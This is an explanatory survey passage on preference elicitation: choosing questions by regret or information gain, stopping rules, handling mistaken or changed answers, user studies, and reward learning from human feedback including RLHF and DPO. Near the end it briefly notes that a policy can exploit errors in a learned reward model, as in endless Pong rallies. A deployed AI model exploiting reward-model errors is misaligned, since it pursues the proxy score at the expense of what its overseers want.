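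The questions get harder when the method is used to learn how someone values uncertain amounts of money. Wei and colleagues approximate the person's utility curve with straight pieces and ask for comparisons between lotteries. Earlier methods typically had people compare a two-outcome lottery with a guaranteed amount. Wei and colleagues use lotteries with one more outcome than the curve has pieces, so that they can produce any cut they want. With ten pieces, the person would have to compare two lotteries with eleven outcomes each. I expect people to make mistakes on such questions, which the proof doesn't allow for.

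In *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026) extend polyhedral questioning to cumulative prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses relative to a reference point and distort probabilities. The value function and the distortion functions are both unknown, and the theory multiplies them together, so an ordinary answer no longer gives a linear inequality. Zhang and colleagues designed four types of question whose answers do give linear constraints. They then calculate how much capital a risky financial position needs in the worst case consistent with the answers.

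### What the person is able to answer

Halving the admissible set can produce questions that nobody can answer reliably. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to move when picking up plates. If every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely, the halving question is whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. Those two speeds look the same to anyone watching, so the answer would be close to random.

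To take this into account, the computer needs a model of how people make mistakes. Bıyık and colleagues assume that the person has a reward function R, a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from obstacles, with unknown weights ω. The person is more likely to choose options with higher reward:

P(choose option k) = exp(R(k)) / Σⱼ exp(R(j)).

The person chooses the option with the higher reward 55% of the time if the difference is 0.2, and 95% of the time if it is 3. The computer keeps a probability for each weight vector. After an answer, it lowers the probabilities of the vectors under which that answer was unlikely, instead of deleting them.

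The information gain of a query is the expected fall in uncertainty about ω. It can also be written as

information gain = H(answer) − E_ω[H(answer given ω)].

H is Shannon entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a choice between two options, one of which has probability p, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 1 bit when both are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. H(answer) is the machine's uncertainty about what the person will say. The other term is the person's own uncertainty, averaged over the weights that are still possible. This uncertainty would remain even if the machine had the right weights.

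Suppose there are two equally likely weight vectors, and people with one favour the opposite option from people with the other. The machine's uncertainty about the answer is then 1 bit. If people choose the option they favour 55% of the time, their own uncertainty about the answer is about 0.993 bits, which leaves an information gain of 0.007 bits. If they choose it 95% of the time, the gain is about 0.71 bits, a hundred times as much. Maximising information gain therefore favours easy questions without a separate bonus for ease. It doesn't favour questions that everyone would answer the same way, because the machine is already certain of the answer and the gain is zero.

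### Why two identical options can look ideal

Many earlier robotics papers chose questions by volume removal, which adapts the share of the admissible set removed to allow for uncertain answers. The computer chooses the question that it expects to remove the most total probability from the weight vectors before it rescales the rest. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with identical options maximises this expected removal.

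For a query with K options, let p̄ₖ be the probability that the person chooses option k, averaged over the possible weight vectors. If the person chooses k, the expected amount removed is 1 − p̄ₖ. This happens with probability p̄ₖ, so the expected amount overall is

Σₖ p̄ₖ(1 − p̄ₖ) = 1 − Σₖ p̄ₖ².

The probabilities add up to one, so the sum of their squares can't be less than 1/K, and the objective can't be more than 1 − 1/K. When all the options are identical, the person chooses each with probability 1/K whatever their weights are. The objective then equals 1 − 1/K exactly, and no other query can beat it. (The published proof averages the squares instead of squaring the averages, but it arrives at the same bound.)

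The computer would learn nothing from the answer, so the information gain is zero, the lowest possible value. Volume removal also can't distinguish the 55% question from the 95% question above, since the computer assigns equal probability to both answers in each case. Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal worked in practice only because the optimisation problem is hard. Solvers got stuck at other, locally optimal queries, which were often more informative.

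### Testing easy questions on simulated and real people

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two objectives on four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, driving near another car, tossing an object into baskets, and reaching past an obstacle with a robot arm. For each task they drew 100 random reward functions and let the computer choose from 500,000 randomly generated queries. They measured accuracy by how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true weights. Learning was faster with information gain on all four tasks.

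Information gain also led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, especially early on, and slightly fewer than random questions. Letting the simulated people answer "about equal" reduced wrong answers further. Allowing this answer helped volume removal too, because identical options no longer maximised its objective, but information gain still learned faster. The simulated people seem to have made their choices by the same kind of formula that the computer used to choose questions, which favours information gain.

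The user study is therefore more important evidence. Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing tasks, and 12 in a task with a physical Fetch robot. They first ranked the features in plain language, to encourage consistent answers. Each then compared 30 pairs of robot movements, 15 chosen by each method, in random order and without being told which method had chosen each pair. After every question, they rated from 1 to 7 how easy it was to choose and said whether they could tell the options apart.

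People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer indistinguishable pairs, and the difference was significant for driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005). After these two tasks, Bıyık and colleagues showed each person the best movement according to each of the two learned reward functions. People preferred the movement from the function learned through information gain (p < 0.05). The researchers skipped this test for the Fetch robot because finding its best movement took too much computation.

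These samples are small, but the final comparison matters more than the ratings because it tests whether easier questions led to behaviour that people liked better. Nobody in the study answered random or regret-based questions, so we don't know how much of the benefit would remain in a comparison with them.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, note that a question between two options can provide at most one bit of information, and that it can help to start with a richer source, such as a demonstration. In their experiments, a simulated person demonstrated the task once and then answered ten questions chosen by volume removal. Reaching the same accuracy without the demonstration took 30 questions in driving, 35 in landing a spacecraft and 20 in reaching with a robot arm. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive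 Autonomy*, also considers rankings of several options and comparisons on a scale.

The 2020 article also reports that people in a test with a real robot complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each new question. Bıyık and colleagues cite later research suggesting that easy questions can mislead people about what the robot has learned. Someone who keeps getting questions with an obvious answer may conclude that the robot hasn't understood their earlier answers.

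### Stopping when an answer costs more than it tells

Information gain can also determine when to stop. Bıyık and colleagues give each query Q a penalty c(Q), for example for the time it takes to answer. The computer looks for the query with the largest information gain minus c(Q). If this difference is negative for every query, it stops.

The proof considers any list of further queries. Their answers may overlap, so the total information from the list is at most the sum of what each query would provide if the computer asked it now. If each query would provide less information than it costs, the total information is less than the total cost, however long the list is. If some query would provide at least as much as it costs, asking it is worthwhile in expectation, or at least does no harm.

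This argument works for a list of questions written in advance, but the computer normally chooses later questions based on earlier answers. Suppose the manager's price for a late minute is in one of four consecutive ranges, with probabilities of 20%, 20%, 30% and 30%. The computer can ask whether the price is above any of the three boundaries, the answers contain no errors, and the burden of each question is counted as 0.98 bits. Asking about the middle boundary gains the most, 0.971 bits, so under the rule the computer asks nothing. But after either answer, two equally likely ranges would remain, and asking about the boundary between them would gain a full bit. Together, the two questions would gain 1.971 bits against a burden of 1.96, so the rule stops too early, though the loss here is only 0.011 bits.

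A similar problem affects the claim that choosing the best question at each step works nearly as well as choosing the best sequence. The 2019 paper included a proof of this, but Bıyık and colleagues wrote in the follow-up that information gain provides no such guarantee. Information gain is submodular, which means that a question adds less when it joins a larger fixed set of questions. But it isn't adaptive submodular, which would require a question's expected value never to rise after an answer. In the example with four ranges, an answer can make another question more valuable.

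The 2020 article tested the stopping rule with simulated people on the same four tasks. The cost function gave a lower cost to questions whose two movements differed mainly in one feature, since such questions may be easier to interpret. It also included a constant, which the researchers set using 100 simulated people. For each person, they found the first point at which accuracy had barely changed over three successive measurements, then calculated the constant that would have stopped the questions there. They averaged these constants and tested the rule on 100 new simulated people. On all four tasks, it stopped close to the point where total information gain minus total cost was highest. Giving every question the same cost produced similar results.

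So the rule does well by the measure it is designed to maximise, but the test doesn't show how good the robot's behaviour was when the questions stopped, or whether a real person would have wanted to stop then. The researchers also needed the true weights to set the constant, because they measured accuracy against them. With a real person, those weights are what the computer is trying to find out.

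### Looking several questions ahead

In the example with A, B and C, the question that was best on its own was the worst one to start a complete session with. The obvious remedy is to consider which questions might follow when choosing each one, but the number of possible sequences grows very quickly. With 20 solutions there are 190 pairs and two possible answers to each, so there are about 54 million different sequences of three questions and answers.

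Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, explore only some of the possible sequences of questions and answers, using Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind the game-playing program AlphaGo. Starting from the answers so far, the computer follows the branches that have looked most promising, adds a new question, and simulates the rest of the session with randomly drawn answers that are likely under its current estimate of the person's preferences. It then updates the average value of every question along the path. It repeats this until it runs out of computing time, then asks whichever possible next question has the highest average value. After the person answers, it searches again.

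The value of a question here is the expected fall in the variance of the estimated preference parameters, added up over the remaining questions. This is another measure of how much the computer learns about the parameters, so a question can also score well when what it reveals may not affect the choice. Like Bıyık and colleagues, Wang and colleagues keep a probability for every possible set of parameters, so a single mistaken answer can't rule out the true one. The search has to update these probabilities for many imagined answers, so they use an approximation that makes each update in under a second.

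In Wang and colleagues' tests on real and artificial data, this approach reduced uncertainty more within a limited number of questions than simpler rules did. They mention two earlier methods that look less far ahead. Sauré and Vielma's method looks one step ahead, and Ciomek and colleagues' method searches trees of questions and answers to an adjustable depth.

The session has a fixed number of rounds, and the computer needs that number to plan its questions. With one question left, it should choose the most informative one, but with five left, it may do better to ask a question that makes the next four more useful. If the decision maker gives up after two, the computer may have prepared for answers it never gets.

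### What the stopping rules guarantee

A session can end when the person is satisfied, or by any of five rules that a computer can check. Four have already come up. The fifth ends the session when expected regret is below a threshold. Expected regret is the average loss from the recommended solution over the possible parameters, weighted by their probabilities. With A, B and C and all weights equally likely, B has an expected regret of 0.90 before the first question. A threshold of 1 would end the session immediately with B, even though someone who cares only about the first cost would lose 3.

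| Stop when | Guarantee | Presupposes | Known before the first question | Known only at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimax regret is at or below the tolerance | No available solution is better than the recommended one by more than the tolerance | The right formula, correct answers and an exact regret calculation | The largest possible loss, and a very loose limit on the number of queries if there are finitely many solutions | The actual number of queries |
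| Expected regret is below a threshold | The average loss is below the threshold, although one person's loss may be larger | The right formula, realistic starting probabilities and a realistic model of mistakes | The limit on the average loss | The number of queries and the largest loss still possible |
| The diameter of the admissible set is below a set precision | The estimated parameters are close to the true ones | The right formula, correct answers and often invented options | The precision and, with the method of Wei and colleagues, a maximum number of queries | Which solution is best, and whether the remaining uncertainty matters for the choice |
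| No query has an information gain above its cost | No fixed list of further queries is expected to provide more information than it costs | The right formula, realistic starting probabilities, a realistic model of mistakes and a cost in bits | Neither the number of queries nor the quality of the choice | The number of queries and the remaining uncertainty |
| The budget of queries is used up | None about quality | A realistic estimate of how many questions the person will answer | The number of queries | The remaining uncertainty |

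Someone planning a session can therefore usually fix either the quality of the result or the number of questions, but not both. A regret tolerance limits how bad the recommendation could be but leaves the length of the session unknown, while a budget limits the length but not the regret. The method of Wei and colleagues limits both length and quality in advance, but the quality it guarantees is the precision of the weights.

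A computer can also combine the rules, for example by stopping when minimax regret falls to €20 or after 15 questions, whichever comes first. If the questions run out first, it can still report the remaining minimax regret. This tells the decision maker the most they could lose by taking the recommended option instead of the best one, although nobody could have guaranteed a particular figure beforehand.

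### Who sets the tolerance or the cost of a question

Every rule in the table contains a number that someone has to supply. The computer can't derive it from the answers because they only show which of two solutions the person prefers. Multiplying every score by ten leaves each comparison unchanged but makes a tolerance of 2 ten times as strict. Similarly, the delivery manager's answers about plans A, B and D fit both a manager who would happily spend an hour to save €5 and one who would refuse to spend a minute to save €50.

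The computer could ask how much avoiding a question is worth to the manager, for instance whether the manager would accept a plan that might be €20 worse to avoid another one. But whether this question is itself worth asking depends on the answer, so at some point somebody has to decide without a further calculation.

The decision maker, or someone entitled to act for them, should normally decide when to stop asking questions, because the decision maker has to live with the chosen solution and usually spends the time answering. A software developer can suggest a default but cannot know how much a slightly worse plan matters to a particular manager. The decision is easiest when the score has familiar units. For example, a manager can weigh the risk that a plan is up to €20 worse than the best one against five more minutes of questions.

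It is much harder to judge how many bits of information justify a question. In the delivery example, a bit that separates plan B from plan D could decide between plans that differ by €200 and 100 late minutes, while a bit that only narrows the price within plan B's range does not change tonight's plan. A bit has no fixed value in terms of the manager's time, so whoever sets the number has to consider what the information is for.

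## What if answers conflict or the preference is still forming?

The stopping rules so far treat every answer as evidence about one fixed preference. But people misread questions, and they change their minds as they find out what is available. In both cases the computer may receive two answers that no single set of weights fits. It should discount whichever answer was a mistake, or the older one if the person has changed their mind.

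### One wrong answer

In the example with A = (2, 10), B = (5, 5) and C = (9, 3), the decision maker with w = 0.45 mistakenly chose A over B, although B was their best option. That answer left only values of w of 0.625 or more and ended the session. The set of admissible weights never grows, so no later answer could have restored 0.45.

If the computer had also asked whether A or C is better, the person would have correctly chosen C, which requires w to be at most 0.5. No number is both above 0.625 and at most 0.5, so the admissible set would have been empty. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (Defresne, Mandi and Guns, 2025) gives this as a reason to avoid methods that delete weights.

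An empty set at least shows that something is wrong, although not which answer is mistaken. The Current Solution Strategy never produces an empty set, because it asks only questions to which both answers are still possible.

Mistakes are likely in all but short sessions. If a person gets 16% of answers wrong, independently, the chance that 15 answers are all correct is 7%. Many of these mistakes do little harm, because people mostly confuse solutions that they value about equally. For example, if w had been 0.62, the person would have lost only 0.04 in value by choosing A over B.

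### Lowering probabilities instead of deleting weights

*Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard, 2020) replaces the admissible set with a probability density p over all weight vectors. The paper assumes that the person perceives the difference in value between two solutions with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ, and chooses the one that seems better. As in the robot studies by Bıyık and colleagues, no answer rules out a weight vector completely.

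Worst-case regret is of little use here, because almost every weight vector remains possible. Bourdache and colleagues therefore average. For costs, the pairwise expected regret of x against y is

PER(x, y, p) = ∫ max{0, f_w(x) − f_w(y)} p(w) dw.

Weights for which x is better count as zero, so they can't cancel out the losses. The max expected regret of x is its largest pairwise expected regret against any rival. The computer uses these averages in the Current Solution Strategy and updates the density after each answer.

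The table applies this to A, B and C. All values of w are equally likely at the start. To keep the arithmetic simple, the computer uses an assumed error rate of 20% for every question.

| Answers so far | If the computer trusts every answer | If it allows for errors | Max expected regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Recommends B | Recommends B | 0.56 |
| A over B (a mistake) | Recommends A and stops | Recommends A | 0.82 |
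| A over B, then C over A | No admissible weights | Recommends B | 0.62 |

After the mistake, both versions recommend A. But the version that allows for errors still has regret well above zero, so its next question is about C, A's strongest rival. The correct answer changes its recommendation back to B.

Two properties of the worst-case procedure no longer hold. The regret rose after the first answer, which can't happen with minimax regret. And the next question would be about A and B again, so the proof that questioning must end fails, because it assumes no pair comes up twice. Asking again helps only if the errors are independent, and someone who misunderstood the units will probably give the same wrong answer again.

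The measure can also make a recommendation look safer than it is. B starts with a max expected regret of 0.56, which compares it with only one rival at a time. Its expected regret in the previous section, measured against whichever solution is best for each w, was 0.90.

For large problems, Bourdache and colleagues draw 100 weight vectors from the density, group them into 20 clusters and alternate between two optimisation programs. The first finds the best recommendation against a short list of rivals. The second searches all solutions for the strongest rival to that recommendation and adds it to the list. The calculation ends when the strongest rival is already on the list. This method can handle knapsack problems with about 2⁹⁹ feasible solutions, with roughly four seconds between questions.

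### Fitting answers that can't all be right

Defresne and colleagues look for the weights that make the answers as a whole most probable. They use the Bradley-Terry model, which is the choice formula of Bıyık and colleagues for two options. It depends only on the difference in utility u, here a weighted sum of the objectives:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(u(y) − u(x))).

If someone compares the same two solutions four times and chooses x three times, no utilities fit all four answers under a strict rule that the chosen solution always has the higher utility. Under a logistic choice model, the maximum-likelihood estimate is that x's utility is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1, which gives x a 75% chance of being chosen each time.

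To fit the weights, the computer minimises the sum of −log P over all answers. Each answer moves the weights by

η × (1 − P) × Δ,

where η is a step size, P is the probability that the current weights give to the person's choice, and Δ is the difference in objective values between the chosen solution and the rejected one. An answer that the model already expected with 95% probability gets a factor of 0.05 and changes little. An answer to which the model gave 5% gets a factor of 0.95. A surprising answer therefore has a strong pull, but later answers can pull the weights back.

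Defresne and colleagues fit 25 weight vectors from different starting points and measure uncertainty by how much the vectors disagree. They choose questions from 10,000 solutions generated in advance, preferring those with high average utility and high disagreement, and disagreement counts more at the start. On routing problems, they also cluster the solutions and take the two options in each question from different clusters. Without clustering, 98% of the pairs were similar, the share of "indifferent" answers rose from 0.7% to 8%, and the average loss rose from 0.5% to 13.5%.

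Both groups tested their methods on simulated people.

| Source | Problem | Noise | Queries | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bourdache and colleagues | Knapsack, 5 objectives | 16% wrong answers | At most 15 | At least 98% of the best possible score on average |
| Bourdache and colleagues | Knapsack, 5 objectives | 24% wrong answers | At most 15 | At least 96% on average |
| Bourdache and colleagues | Allocation, 5 objectives | 14% or 21% wrong answers | At most 15 | About 86% from the fourth query at the worse noise level |
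| Defresne and colleagues | Configuring a PC | Bradley-Terry | 100 | Average loss of 2.2%, below 10% after 50 queries |
| Defresne and colleagues | Routes with 10 stops, 5 objectives | Bradley-Terry | 100 | Average loss of 0.5%, below 10% after 20 queries |

On the knapsack problems at the higher noise level, Bourdache and colleagues also tested a method that treats every answer as correct. It needed fewer questions, but its recommendation scored no more than 94% on any of the 50 problems and 90% or less on three quarters of them. The Bayesian method scored at least 95% on three quarters of the problems from the sixth question onwards. Each simulated person in these tests cared about only one of the five objectives, so the first recommendation was poor and questions could improve it a lot. People with more balanced preferences might benefit less.

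In the tests by Defresne and colleagues, the error rate depended on how close the two solutions were. Of the 20 simulated people, 80% would have been indifferent between the recommended PC and their true optimum. For routes, the figure was 100%. The Choice Perceptron, an earlier method that also tolerates errors, reached 55% for PCs and 75% for routes. The routes came from problems that the computer had not asked about, so the learned weights also worked on new problems.

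In both studies, the simulated people made the kind of errors that the fitting method assumed. Real people may err differently, for example by always favouring the option on the left.

Allowing for errors also means giving up the certificate. Bourdache and colleagues stop asking questions when the minimax expected regret stabilises, but it can stabilise at a high value. Even a low value is an average over possible weights rather than this person's loss. Defresne and colleagues always ask 100 questions and leave a stopping rule to future work. The 2.2% figure can be calculated only because the simulation contains the true weights.

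### When the person has changed their mind

These error models assume that the true weights stay fixed. Suppose the computer starts with three equally likely prices for a late minute, €0.40, €1.30 and €3.00, and again uses a 20% error rate for answers. Early in the session, the delivery manager chooses plan A over plan B because A is cheaper. The manager then works out what 400 late minutes would mean for customers and chooses D over B. The computer now gives the lowest and highest prices a probability of 44% each and recommends B as the safest compromise, although the manager has rejected B both times. Without the first answer, it would have recommended D.

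An analyst could give older answers less weight, for instance by multiplying each answer's log-likelihood by a factor that falls with its age. Neither method does this.

Early answers are likely to be less informative than later ones. *Assessing the Performance of Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz, 2021), a survey of 45 papers, distinguishes two phases of a session. In the learning phase, the decision maker explores different solutions, finds out how strongly the objectives conflict and which wishes are feasible, and settles on a region of interest. In the decision phase, they search within that region for the solution they prefer most. They can give more accurate information as they learn. Their preferences are also local, since the extra cost someone would accept to avoid one late minute can depend on whether the evening has 400 late minutes or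 140. An early answer about plans far from the final region may therefore be sincere but still be a poor guide to the final choice.

*Interactive multiobjective optimization from a learning perspective* (Belton, Branke and colleagues, 2008) separates what the decision maker learns from what the formal model learns. Regret and information gain measure only the model's progress. A question can leave both unchanged and still be useful because it shows the decision maker a kind of plan they hadn't considered.

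In *Parallel approaches to parametric optimization and the convergence of interactive decision support*, Wierzbicki (2000) starts the decision phase when the decision maker asks for help checking whether a better solution exists. They can change their targets freely until then, after which he assumes their preferences are stable. In incremental elicitation, this would suggest resetting the admissible set when the decision phase begins. This requires some extra questions, but it keeps exploratory answers from ruling out the weights the person ends up with.

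### Stopping when the person is convinced

A session can also end when the decision maker is convinced, without a computed rule. According to the survey by Afsar and colleagues, being convinced should mean having learned enough about the problem and one's own preferences to be sure that nothing significantly better is available.

The person also decides what counts as "significantly". In *Convergence of Interactive Procedures of Multiobjective Optimization and Decision Support*, Wierzbicki points out that convergence depends on assumptions about the decision maker's behaviour, and proposes an indifference threshold below which an increase in value doesn't count. If the person switches solutions only for an improvement of at least t, and no solution is better than the first by more than V, they can switch at most V/t times, provided their preferences don't change.

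Wierzbicki's 2000 article turns this into a test that needs no weights. The decision maker sets thresholds for each objective. Suppose the manager has settled on plan B and considers differences below €50 or 20 minutes negligible. A gain of €100 or 50 minutes justifies switching if nothing gets noticeably worse, and a loss of €150 or 100 minutes is unacceptable. The computer first looks for a plan with such a gain and no noticeable loss. If none exists, it looks for a plan that is noticeably better on more objectives than it is noticeably worse on, with no unacceptable loss. Plans A and D fail because of their losses, and C has one noticeable gain and one noticeable loss. B therefore remains the choice, and the session can end. A new plan costing €1,030 with 180 late minutes would beat it. The second test is rather crude when there are many objectives, because it counts gains and losses without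 comparing their sizes.

Kaliszewski and Michalowski (1997), in *Psychological Stability of Solutions in the Multiple Criteria Decision Problems*, worried that people would reach a good solution and then abandon it. Detailed information about trade-offs can lead people to reverse earlier preferences, or to pursue a large gain on one objective while forgetting the levels they had already accepted on another. Kaliszewski and Michalowski call a solution psychologically stable if its objective values are satisfactory and its global trade-offs are acceptable. A global trade-off is the most that one objective can improve per unit lost on another, without making any third objective worse.

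From plan A, the manager can save up to 1.6 late minutes per extra euro by moving to B. From B, the best rate is 0.5 minutes per euro, by moving to D. A manager who is satisfied with A may therefore keep wanting to spend a little more, while one who chooses B has less reason to reconsider. In Kaliszewski and Michalowski's procedure, the person says which objectives should improve and sets upper limits on the trade-offs. The computer looks for a solution that improves those objectives and, if its trade-offs exceed the limits, moves to the closest solution whose trade-offs don't. The person then evaluates the new solution in the same way. Kaliszewski and Michalowski expect people to look mainly at objective values at first and at trade-offs later, when the remaining solutions are all good enough.

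### How satisfied people were with three methods

In *An experimental design for comparing interactive methods based on their desirable properties*, Afsar, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2024) measured satisfaction among 164 economics and business students at the University of Málaga, whose average age was 19. The students had to balance economic, social and environmental objectives in a sustainability problem. Each student used only one method, so the researchers could ask more questions without tiring them.

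Sixty-four students used E-NAUTILUS, starting from a poor solution and repeatedly choosing between points that were better on every objective, so they never had to give anything up. Another 44 used NIMBUS, where they looked at a Pareto-optimal solution and said which objectives should improve and which could get worse. The other 56 named target levels, as in Wierzbicki's reference point method (RPM), and got four solutions each time. None of these methods calculates regret, so the experiment is evidence about satisfaction as a stopping rule, not about incremental elicitation itself.

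The researchers introduced the problem and the method two weeks in advance. The session took about 45 minutes, with some questions during the search and most afterwards. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Statement | E-NAUTILUS | NIMBUS | RPM | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I had to work hard to find the final solution | 3.84 | 4.27 | 4.60 | 0.0125 |
| It took too many iterations | 3.21 | 4.37 | 4.23 | 0.0006 |
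| I felt tired | 2.95 | 4.34 | 4.25 | 0.0001 |
| I felt frustrated | 3.51 | 4.22 | 3.92 | 0.12 |
| I am satisfied with the ease of the task | 5.48 | 5.44 | 5.00 | 0.03 |
| I think the solution I found is the best one | 4.33 | 5.05 | 4.28 | 0.04 |
| I am satisfied with the solution I chose | 5.14 | 5.68 | 4.81 | 0.007 |

E-NAUTILUS was the least tiring, even though its users spent the most time, averaging 16 minutes compared with about 14 for the other two groups. NIMBUS users were the most satisfied with their solution and the most confident that it was the best. Afsar and colleagues conclude that methods without trade-offs suit the learning phase and that NIMBUS suits the decision phase. This is plausible, but nobody in the experiment switched methods.

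The evidence is also stronger for tiredness than for satisfaction. The researchers compared the groups on 30 ratings and counted p-values below 0.05 as significant, so we would expect one or two significant differences by chance. A strict correction for 30 comparisons would lower the threshold to about 0.0017. The differences in tiredness and the perceived number of iterations would remain significant, but the differences in satisfaction and confidence would not.

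### Satisfied, or only tired?

People may say they are satisfied because they want to finish. The 2021 survey by Afsar and colleagues reports that sessions in real applications have surprisingly few iterations. This may be because people feel losses more strongly than gains, so every trade-off between Pareto-optimal solutions is stressful. They may also be anchored, meaning that the first solutions they see influence what they later consider good. The survey therefore calls for ways to keep people from stopping too early.

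The Málaga experiment gives some evidence against fatigue as the main explanation. NIMBUS and RPM users were about equally tired, yet NIMBUS users were the most satisfied and RPM users the least. When Afsar and colleagues asked why people had stopped, 40 of 44 NIMBUS users, 50 of 64 E-NAUTILUS users and 40 of 56 RPM users said they had found a satisfactory solution. But these are group averages and self-reports, and a tired person may sincerely believe a solution is good enough.

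The experiment can't rule out anchoring. That would require giving people different starting solutions and checking whether they reach different final ones. E-NAUTILUS might be especially prone to anchoring, since everything looks good compared with a deliberately poor starting point. The researchers also left the analysis of the final solutions to future work, so we don't know whether the most satisfied students found better solutions than the others. Students with no stake in the outcome can also stop more easily than a manager who has to defend the plan.

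A calculated certificate avoids these problems because fatigue doesn't affect the calculation. Defenders of stopping by satisfaction can reply that the certificate is worthless if the manager's preference has changed, because it then relies on some answers the manager no longer agrees with.

This is a good reason not to rely on an old certificate, but it isn't a reason to do without one. The computer can recalculate the regret as soon as the manager withdraws an answer. It can also find a better plan that the manager has never seen. Asking whether the manager is satisfied wouldn't reveal that plan, since a manager might be happy with plan A only because nobody had mentioned plan B.

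The computer could check for changed preferences by repeating a few early questions near the end, ideally after a break and with the options in a different order. If the manager then gives an answer that fits the rest, the odd one was probably a slip. If the manager gives the new answer again, the older answers about similar plans need checking too. This need not make sessions much longer, because the last ten or so questions of the corner method typically served only as proof. An analyst could use a few of those to check that the person still agrees with the answers the proof depends on.

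## How does reward learning from human feedback compare?

The delivery manager chooses one plan for one evening. A robot or a chatbot acts repeatedly, and each action affects the situations it faces later, so the choice is among policies. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012; first published in 2009) showed that minimax regret also works for choosing policies. In a Markov decision process, each action earns a reward and determines the probabilities of the next situation. Regan and Boutilier assume that the computer has these probabilities but not the rewards, which depend on what a particular person wants.

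A policy can be summarised by how often it leads to each action in each situation, with later occasions counting slightly less. If f lists these frequencies and r lists the rewards, the policy's value is r·f, the sum of every frequency times its reward. This is linear in the unknown rewards, just as a weighted sum is linear in the weights. The minimax regret is therefore

min over f of [max over r and g of (r·g − r·f)],

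where g is any rival policy and r is any list of rewards that fits the answers so far.

Suppose a delivery robot uses the pavement six times and the road four times under policy f, and the pavement twice and the road eight times under policy g. It waits at the depot five times under both, so the reward for waiting cancels out when the policies are compared, and nobody has to ask about it. The value of f minus the value of g is four times the difference between the pavement reward and the road reward. If the pavement reward is between 3 and 8 and the road reward is between 0 and 3, f is at least as good as g whatever the exact rewards are.

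In Regan and Boutilier's method, each question is whether the reward for one action in one situation is at least a certain amount. Their version of the Current Solution Strategy multiplies the width of each reward's remaining range by how often the recommended policy or its strongest rival takes that action in that situation. It then halves the range with the largest product.

They tested this on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. The regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, when the remaining ranges still added up to 67.8% of their original length. Always halving the widest range shrank the total to 15.6% but reduced the regret more slowly. The recommended policy was close to optimal after fewer than 50 questions, and the later questions mainly served to prove it.

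In a second test, the computer divided resources between two servers. It asked about only 12% of the 900 combinations of situation and action, and the regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. Here Regan and Boutilier used a faster approximation that can understate the regret, so the result doesn't guarantee that the regret was that low. As in the tests of incremental elicitation, a program answered the questions without making mistakes.

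### Learning the reward with a neural network

This method needs a list of all situations and a separate reward for every action in each one. A video game has far too many possible screens for that. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used a neural network that calculates the reward from what the system observes and does, so it can also score situations nobody has been asked about.

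People watched pairs of clips of the system's behaviour, with each clip lasting one or two seconds. They picked the better clip, called the two equally good, or said they couldn't compare them. A network predicted the reward at each moment, and a clip's score was the sum of these predictions. Christiano and colleagues fitted the network to the choices with the Bradley-Terry model, assuming a 10% chance that the person answered at random. Meanwhile, the policy kept training on the predicted rewards and producing new clips.

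To choose questions, they trained three reward networks on different random samples of the answers. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and asked about the pairs on which the networks' predictions differed most. They call this a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate the value of each answer. In some tasks, this method worked worse than asking about random pairs.

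In simulated robotics, the policies trained with 700 human answers per task came close to those trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed for Atari games, with 5,500 answers per game. On Qbert, the system didn't learn to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, human feedback worked better than the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, with 900 answers in less than an hour. The results with human answers come from a single run per task.

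These are far more questions than most tests of incremental elicitation use, but each answer took only three to five seconds. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. They concluded that reducing the number of answers further would bring diminishing returns.

The timing of people's answers also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the start of training, the reward network learned only from judgements of an untrained system's clumsy behaviour. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies. Asking more questions later in training can correct this because people then see what the policy has started doing.

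### The loop for a language model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual process for chatbots. Developers first train a language model on good answers written by people. RLHF then consists of four steps:

1. The policy generates two responses to a prompt.
2. A person chooses the better one.
3. The developers adjust the reward model so that it gives this choice a higher probability.
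4. They adjust the policy so that it gives responses with higher predicted rewards more often.

The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that produces a single score. LLaMA 7B, a widely used model, represents a prompt and response by 4,096 features, so a linear score would have 4,096 weights. Developers normally adjust the rest of the network too.

In the fourth step, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, because a policy that moves too far can exploit errors in the reward model. If τ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

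π(y given x) ∝ π₀(y given x) × exp(r(x, y)/τ),

where x is the prompt, y is the response and r is the reward. Suppose the starting policy gives two responses equally often and τ is 1. If the better response has a reward 1.1 higher, the best policy gives it 75% of the time, and if the gap is 2.2, 90% of the time. So the best policy depends on the size of the gap, not only on which response is better. For the delivery manager, by contrast, plan B was best over a wide range of prices. Small errors in the reward do change the best policy only slightly.

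Solving the same formula for the reward gives r = τ log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when someone compares two responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this to train the policy directly on people's choices, without a reward model.

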